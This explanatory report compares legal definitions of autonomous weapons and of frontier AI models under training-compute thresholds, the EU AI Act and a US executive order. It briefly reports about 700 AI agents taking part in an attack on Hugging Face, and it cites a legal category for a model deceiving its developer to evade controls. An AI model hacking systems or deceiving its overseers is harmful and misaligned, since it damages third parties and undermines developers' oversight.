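A system falls outside a definition that requires every listed attribute if it lacks just one, so an army might try to avoid this definition by leaving the final choice to a person. For example, a system could find vehicles, rank them and aim at each in turn, while the officer who formally selects the targets has three seconds to approve each attack.

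Sari accepts that the problem is real but thinks "and/or" is the wrong solution. Sari argues that if a person either identifies or selects the targets, that person is in effect choosing them in advance and the weapon only carries out the attack. Sari would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly, and focus on how people and the machine divide the work. This approach is better, but it will cover the officer's case only if inspectors look at what the officer does in those three seconds. European data protection regulators do something similar when they refuse to count token reviews as human involvement.

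An army can also use separate systems to choose targets and to attack them. Israel's Habsora proposes targets to analysts, reportedly checking, for example, whether a suspect's telephone is at a particular address, but it does not fire weapons. It is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and neither is the ordinary guided bomb that a crew later drops on the address. The UN text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), partly addresses this separation by defining a weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. But a system that relies on a person to pass on its proposals does not act "without intervention", even if that person gives them little thought.

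### Four weapons

| Weapon | US directive | UN experts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Excluded by name | Not named, but delegates widely regard it as outside |
| Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | Outside, because a person chose the target |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Covered, but exempt from senior review | Covered on the plain wording |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Covered, and subject to senior review | Covered |

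A landmine, like the thermostat, has a sensor and an actuator, and once armed it explodes without human intervention. The Red Cross has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Its 2015 explanation of "select" began with "search for or detect", which a pressure plate arguably does. Sari answers that a mine makes no choice, because it applies no criteria and only reacts to whatever steps on it. The UN experts have left mines to an existing protocol of the CCW, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* explicitly excludes them.

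Excluding mines by name is safe for simple mines but not for those that can select targets. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine waited in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine by its sound, but did not respond to surface ships. It selected targets much as a modern loitering munition does, yet the directive's exclusion would apply to it because it was a mine. California's unconditional exclusion of spam filters has the same flaw.

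A heat-seeking missile steers toward a hot object, normally an aircraft the pilot has already chosen. If it follows a decoy flare instead, people would say that it missed, not that it selected the flare. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because its operator selects the "individual targets or specific target groups" that it attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the Pentagon interprets "specific target groups", which might include a formation that a drone's own camera has to find.

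Whether a missile selects its own target can also depend on how a crew uses it. A missile that homes on radar signals does not select a target when a crew fires it at a particular radar. It does if the crew releases the same missile to attack any radar in a large area.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. In automatic mode it searches for threats, assesses and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit, without an operator's input. A missile may be only seconds away, so the ship could be sunk if the gun had to wait for an operator's permission to fire.

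The American definition covers Phalanx, and American policy permits it. The earlier text of the Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed vehicles and installations against attacks that came too fast or in too great numbers, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. The 2023 version exempts such defenses from senior review. According to Breaking Defense, it also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, if they fire only at equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought this would make it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The Pentagon can use a broad definition because the exemptions spare the weapons it already relies on most of the directive's burden.

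The word "lethal" is also hard to apply to Phalanx, since sailors use the gun against missiles, not people. In September 2026, South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence of the UN text, while New Zealand worried that this could make the definition too narrow (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The addition should make little difference for Phalanx if the test is what a weapon can do, because its shells can kill.

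Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, most clearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. It flies over an area chosen by its operators, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and dives onto a match without further human approval. Its operators decide that it will attack enemy radars, but the Harpy selects which one. Neither the directive nor the UN text prohibits it.

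### Why states disagree about "select"

Militaries usually use "target selection" to mean much more than what the Harpy does. In NATO's procedure, as Sari describes it, political leaders approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Analysts investigate candidates, reviewers check that attacking them would be lawful, commanders rank and approve them, and the crew confirms that it has found the right target. If "select" means all of this, no deployed weapon selects its targets. The most commonly cited case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a UN panel described as having a "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Sari points out that the panel's account doesn't establish that the drone carried out the whole process itself.

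If "select" means matching what a sensor detects to a stored description, weapons have been selecting targets for decades. The United Kingdom argued against that conclusion in 2018, saying that systems such as Phalanx detect targets that fit parameters set by a person but do not select them by their own reasoning. On the British view, the definition would cover only weapons with something like judgment and would exclude nearly every weapon that now causes concern.

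The UN text of June 2026 excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". It still covers a weapon if people determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, as the Harpy's operators do. This distinction is sensible, but "group" could easily become a loophole, because it might mean all the tanks in a valley or all the tanks in a country.

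The Red Cross and several states preferred "group of specific targets", which Bangladesh said would make clear that a human had determined each target in the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets" but stated its meaning for the record before the experts adopted their report, according to a United Nations transcript. He gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified themselves. He said the exclusion does not apply if the weapon selects which members of a category to attack.

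The chair's explanation does not address an objection about time that Brazil and Ireland had raised. Suppose an operator sees six military trucks at noon and sends a weapon to destroy them. The weapon arrives four hours later, when two trucks have left and two ambulances have joined the column. A person determined the group, but based that decision on the column as it was at noon. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates, and supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

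The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. SAE's levels for cars do depend on the manufacturer's intent, so a carmaker can stay at level 2 by making the driver responsible for watching. If a weapon can choose targets by itself, its manufacturer cannot avoid the UN definition by writing in the manual that an operator should choose each one.

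### China's five characteristics

China took a very different approach in a position paper of April 2018. It gave lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics, and left room for more:

- lethality: the weapon carries enough force to kill;
- autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
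- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features, none of the four weapons above qualifies. Phalanx has an off switch. The heat-seeking missile and the Harpy attack particular kinds of object and learn nothing. The old-fashioned landmine comes closest. It kills without human control, is hard to stop once laid, and cannot tell a soldier from a child, so the only feature it lacks is the ability to learn.

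That same month, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Such a ban would have constrained almost nothing, because China's definition covers only indiscriminate weapons, which humanitarian law already prohibits. Armies also have little reason to want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target, since it might attack their own forces.

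In 1995 the CCW's members agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely in war. Blinding lasers were practical weapons that several countries had been developing, so the ban made those countries give something up. It is therefore a limited precedent for the argument that the best time to ban a weapon is before anyone has it.

In 2022 China kept the five characteristics but applied them only to what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous as long as they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law. The distinction assumes that autonomy is tolerable in a weapon people can control and use lawfully, so states can ban the first group and regulate the second. Many governments that want a treaty favor the same structure, which Switzerland calls a two-tier approach.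 A less charitable explanation is that the distinction lets China support a ban while it continues to build autonomous weapons. The American analyst Elsa Kania had already described China's 2018 position as "strategic ambiguity".

China's two categories leave a wide gap. A drone that nobody can recall, but that attacks only tanks and learns nothing, isn't unacceptable, because it lacks two of the five required characteristics. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China could close the gap and give the ban some effect by treating a weapon as unacceptable if it had *any* of the last three characteristics.

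A broad definition does not guarantee a strong ban either. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 covers the Harpy, but its main prohibition applies to weapons that existing law already forbids, namely those that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The broad definition matters because of the draft's other provisions, under which states should limit where and for how long a weapon operates, make sure people can deactivate it in time, and review it again after significant changes.

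### Agreement on the definition, but not on a treaty

On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted its report, including the definition, by consensus. Consensus was possible partly because the report was not binding. An earlier draft said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty, according to another United Nations transcript.

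Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that the definition was descriptive, and repeated its opposition to a legally binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. A government can evidently agree on what an autonomous weapon is without agreeing to new law about it. ThePrint reported in March that the United States has used a broad definition since 2012 and, like Russia, argues that existing law is enough. In 2018, China supported a ban but defined autonomous weapons very narrowly.

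The two disagreements still affect each other. States accept broad wording more readily when it has few consequences, as Congress did with electronic agents. If states negotiate binding limits, those that own Phalanx or homing missiles will have good reason to reopen the wording, and the text expressly allows certain types of weapon to be excluded later.

By September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough. At its Review Conference in Geneva in November, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites two EU diplomats as saying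 that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

Early on November 21, the conference agreed that countries would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and that an expert group would report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

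Thöni expects the experts to settle over the next two years which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate. The September definition doesn't separate the two groups, because it covers both Phalanx and the Harpy and would cover a drone that targeted people by their appearance. The experts will need a further definition to distinguish these weapons, and it will probably have to specify what a weapon attacks as well as how it chooses its targets.

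## Frontier models defined by training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls the term "a moving label" that laws in the EU and some US states tie to computing power. They measure it by the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Unlike autonomy and tool use, training compute describes only how much calculation went into making a system, not what the system does.

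### The thresholds

| Source | Training compute | What else the model needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | More than 10²³ | It generates language, or makes images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | It is a general-purpose AI model | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | It is a foundation model | Frontier model |
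| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | It is a foundation model with a link to New York | Frontier model |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from a technology think tank, reports that the definitions in Illinois's law and a draft federal bill match California's.

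AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows that a foundation model must meet all of three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set;
- its developer designed it for "generality of output";
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

These conditions exclude a neural network that only plays chess, however much compute its training took. Nearly all large language models meet them, so the compute threshold is the main way to separate one such model from another.

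The conditions can also exclude a dangerous model. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that reads and writes only DNA sequences. The company could argue that the training data are not broad and the output is not general, even though SB 53 lists help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks it addresses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The states copied the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ but not the biological one.

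California and New York classify a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only a large one must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing would therefore have only the first two duties and would not face the main penalties, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes California's civil penalties as applying to large developers, and New York's text limits its main penalties in the same way.

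The EU has no revenue test. A company whose general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### How to count the operations

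A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. A language model contains parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training software then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore

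C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 4% below the American threshold and almost ten times the European one. The developer then trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If this takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the model becomes a frontier model in California and New York.

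It does so only because both laws count later training. Their total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Without that rule, a developer could end its first run just below the threshold, do the rest of the training under another name and never be subject to either law.

Reinforcement learning uses computation both to generate attempts and to learn from them, and neither law specifies whether both count. Generating each token takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N more. In the example, 5 × 10²⁴ operations are enough for about 1.6 trillion tokens of attempts. A developer that counted only the learning would get 3.75 × 10²⁴ operations for this stage and 9.975 × 10²⁵ in total, and would conclude that the law did not apply. The better reading counts both, because the statutes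 include computing for reinforcement learning without excepting any part of it.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its original run would take a tenth as many operations, 9.6 × 10²⁴, and fall below even the EU's threshold. But such a model can be far more capable than an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters that took the same number of operations to train.

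An auditor with access to the developer's records can check the estimate against the hardware. For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at an average of 40% of that rate for 100 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and recalculate them, which can add another 2 × N × D operations. The original run in the example would then take 1.28 × 10²⁶ operations, although the finished model would be the same. The EU's guidelines let providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough for most models, but a provider that reported 9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

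A bigger gap appears when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, and an unrelated company then adds reinforcement learning using another 5 × 10²⁴. The total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so the improved model is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much itself. The model therefore appears to have no frontier developer to carry out the duties that the law places on developers. A regulator could reply that the second company's total includes the original run, because the definition of a frontier model counts that run. The New York text has the same wording and the same problem.

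### Models above a threshold that should not be

The EU's lowest threshold has the most counterexamples because 10²³ operations is no longer a large amount of training compute. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission gives examples of narrow models that exceed the threshold but fall outside the definition. Models that only play chess or forecast weather are excluded because they do not produce the listed kinds of output. A model that only transcribes speech is a true counterexample because it generates language and exceeds 10²³ operations, yet the Commission excludes it for being able to do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission can exclude it without rewriting the criteria because it presents them only as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

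Old models are harder to exclude. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Its training compute will still be above that figure in 2035, when it may be less capable than a model that runs on a cheap phone. SB 53 has no procedure for removing it from the law's scope, but under the EU's AI Act, its provider could argue that its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models.

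Keeping an old model on the list adds little burden, though. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A large developer must also keep its risk plan up to date, but it would have to do that for its newer frontier models anyway.

A wasteful developer can also cross the threshold with a mediocre model, for instance by training on poor data. This matters more for a new company than for an established one, because the new company has to learn what the law requires even though its model poses no threat, although the revenue test exempts it from the heaviest duties.

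### Capable models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, backslashN notes on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

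This is strong evidence that SB 53's definition of a frontier model misses models at the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said that progress could speed up further without larger training runs if AI systems do more of the research. A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later.

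Developers can also make a capable model cheaply by training it on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, a method called distillation. The Center for Data Innovation lists distillation, quantization (storing each parameter with fewer digits) and pruning (deleting parameters that matter little) as ways to get much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. The law may treat these methods differently. A quantized or pruned copy is a modified version of the original model, so the original training run should still count toward its training compute. A distilled model can be a new model whose parameters start as random numbers, so its developer can argue that none of the larger model's training counts.

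The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature originally passed, defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It also qualified if a developer distilled it from such a model using more than $5 million worth of compute.

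The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. At that price, New York's distillation clause would have applied from about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of the main threshold. The $100 million requirement is flawed because it depends on the price of computing. At V3's price, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. If the price halved, they would cost $85 million, and a model trained with the same number of operations would no longer qualify.

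The distillation clause covered less than it appeared to. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have met the technical part of the definition but had no duties under the act. The clause therefore mainly covered smaller models from companies that the act already regulated. It also required the larger model to be a frontier model through its own training, so if a company distilled a medium-sized model and then distilled a small one from that, the clause did not cover the small one.

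The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment, repealed the article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also replaced the spending test for large developers with the revenue test. The change gave companies a single definition for both states but removed the only one of these American provisions that mentioned distillation.

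Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 12 trillion tokens of text, and its developer uses them to train a new model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities to count, so the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the small model is above the EU's threshold. The American laws do not mention synthetic data, and the model would be far below their threshold of 10²⁶ even if they counted it. A developer that buys the text from another company may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

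None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after release. Newer models often improve their answers by reasoning at length first, so the same model may perform much better with a million tokens of reasoning than with a thousand. Adding this compute to the training total would make little sense, because the total would then depend on how much people use the model. If users of the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens a day, they would use more operations in four months than its developer used to train it, and the model would be no more capable. A legislator could instead ask how well the model performs with ample compute for each task, but that would be a test of capability rather than a compute threshold.

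The software around a model also affects what it can do. Without further training, a developer can give an existing model better tools, a longer memory or hundreds of copies of itself to work with. SB 53 partly accounts for this, because the harm it addresses can involve a frontier model combined with other software. But if a model is below the threshold, improving the software around it does not bring it within the law.

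About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold, IT之家 reports, but that can be only part of the explanation, because SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition generally requires death, injury or damage above $1 billion. The main alternative is that the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that met none of these conditions would not have had to be reported even if the model had taken 10²⁷ operations to train.

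### Chips made to fit a limit

After the A800, Nvidia also designed its next-generation chip for China, the H800, around the 2022 export rule's limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It was as fast as the H100 for the kinds of calculation most used in AI.

DeepSeek trained V3, one of the strongest openly available models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The chips had technically complied with the original US export limit, and the training used less than a third of the EU's compute threshold. The 2023 revision of the US rule covered the H800, but DeepSeek could keep using the chips it already had.

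AI developers could imitate Nvidia by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, but they have much less reason to. The export rule put Nvidia's sales in China at risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires documents that the leading developers were mostly publishing already. Avoiding that paperwork would not justify giving up useful training. Developers have more reason to stay under the threshold when a law's duties are heavier, so a state that required a license for models meeting the same definition should expect more training runs to end just below 10²⁶.

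Anthropic's low training compute totals are not evidence that it is avoiding regulation. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### How many models are above each threshold

| Threshold | Counted so far | Forecasts |
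|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | More than 30 by June 2025 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ | None before February 2025 | About 30 by 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028; more than 200 by 2030 |

The counts and the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Its forecasts cover only models it considers notable. The ranges for 2028 come from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which gives each range a 90% chance of containing the true number.

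All of these figures depend on estimates, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. If they made the same mistake about other companies, the published counts of models above 10²⁶ are too high, and the forecasts may be too.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. It also argues that the threshold never had a strong technical basis, since the Biden administration chose it when no model on the market had reached it. The second point is fair, but the first exaggerates the burden, which depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. A company with twelve frontier models needs only one plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the additional report on each model can be part of the technical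 documentation that developers usually publish anyway.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that SB 53's threshold can also miss some of the best models, even though it can cover hundreds of ordinary ones by 2030. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but miss more capable ones, while lowering it would cover more of both.

### Compute as a first filter

Regulators need to know early which models to examine, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as an "initial filter" for choosing them. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can measure compute and have to plan for it before training, when there is no finished model to test, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler do not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

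SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definition against set criteria, including whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two. A developer that has chosen its model's size and data can calculate the total with one line of arithmetic. Outsiders could in principle verify that total from electricity use and chip records, but hardly anyone outside the companies currently has the data. The public learned Anthropic's totals only because the company chose to disclose them.

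A first filter should be set low, because a later examination can release a harmless model that was caught, but a dangerous model that was missed may never be examined. This argument supports the EU's approach better than California's. In the EU, exceeding 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the provider can challenge. In California, exceeding 10²⁶ is a condition of coverage, so for a general-purpose language model the filter is in effect the whole test. California also requires large developers to assess what their frontier models can do, but only models above the compute threshold count as frontier models.

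A California threshold of 10²⁵ operations would fit the argument better. It would cover more small developers, but the revenue test already exempts them from the heaviest duties. Anthropic's proposal would protect them further by applying the lower threshold only to large developers. A small company with an efficient training method could then build a very capable model outside the law, as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

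### Changing the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust them by regulation, but amendments removed this provision in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The same amendments raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

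The first recommendations concern the same fault that Anthropic's figures show, because the department must consider how to make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department may not have planned to use such evidence, since it accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, lists the deadline but no filed report.

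New York's new oversight office will include any recommended changes in its annual reports, which start in 2028. It can also make rules to carry out the act. The office could use those rules to settle how to count reinforcement learning or synthetic data, but it probably could not change the 10²⁶ threshold, because the legislature wrote it into the statute.

The 10²⁶ threshold becomes harder to change when legislatures copy it from each other. California's department must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft federal bill closely tracks the state laws. Congress could therefore adopt 10²⁶ because California uses it, and California could then keep it partly because Congress does.

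A legislature could avoid repeated amendments by making the threshold relative. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law applied, because that would depend on its competitors' undisclosed training runs. One enormous training run could also exempt every other company. If a company used 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and the efficient Claude models would be even further below it than they are now.

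California may come to rely less on its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On November 18, a report for Governor Newsom recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature applied the standards that broadly, a model would no longer be exempt just because its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The legislature would also have to decide how much of the burden a small developer should bear.

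## Frontier models defined by capability or by official decision

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used too little training compute to count as frontier models under California law, although some were among the most capable in the world. A legislator who wants to cover such models can define them by what they can do, or let an official decide which ones the law covers. The two approaches usually go together, because someone has to choose the capability tests and judge whether a result is high enough.

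### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

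Suppose one company trains a small model that can complete long programming tasks alone, using a command line, and sells it to 400 businesses. Another company's model is equally small and can only summarize documents and draft emails, but it comes with an accounting package that 12,000 European businesses use. The table shows whether each criterion favors designation.

| Annex XIII criterion | Programming model | Office model |
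|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | Unclear | No |
| Training compute | No | No |
| Kinds of input and output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Test results, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Yes | No |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | No | Yes |
| Number of registered end users | No | Yes |

Annex XIII sets no minimum number of criteria and no weights, so the European Commission does not have to designate models by counting the criteria they meet. Counting would lead it to designate the office model before the programming model. It would also give size too much weight, because the first three criteria measure much the same thing. Training compute depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy or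 use of tools "can be decisive", so the programming model could qualify on one criterion.

The reach criterion has some justification, because a fault in the office model could disrupt thousands of businesses on the same morning, which is a systemic risk in the ordinary sense. The tools criterion is harder to apply, because tools usually belong to the software around a model. If the developer releases the programming model without a command line and its customers add one, the Commission has to decide whether the model "has access to" the command line.

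A developer cannot easily design a model to escape a list of criteria that have no set weights, because it does not know which attribute to remove. This uncertainty is not unfair to the developer, who does not break the law by guessing wrong. The extra duties apply to a model below the compute threshold only after the Commission designates it. American state laws grant no similar power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, lists direct designation of smaller models among the reasons the EU's rules cover more models.

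### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations may argue against the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

Because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, an old model can drop out of the category without changing, and a competitor's progress may be the provider's best argument that it has. But if one company develops a far more capable model, its rivals can argue that their models no longer match the most advanced ones, although those models are as dangerous as before.

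A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which should let customers and competitors see the results of these decisions, though not necessarily the evidence behind them.

### A classified threshold

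The United States has a category that depends on capability alone. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. CSIS says this increased the administration's concern about frontier AI. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

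The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order contains no score, list of tasks or compute figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term.

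The test covers only the danger of hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was a frontier model under California law. A small model that was very good at finding software flaws could qualify under the test but not under California law.

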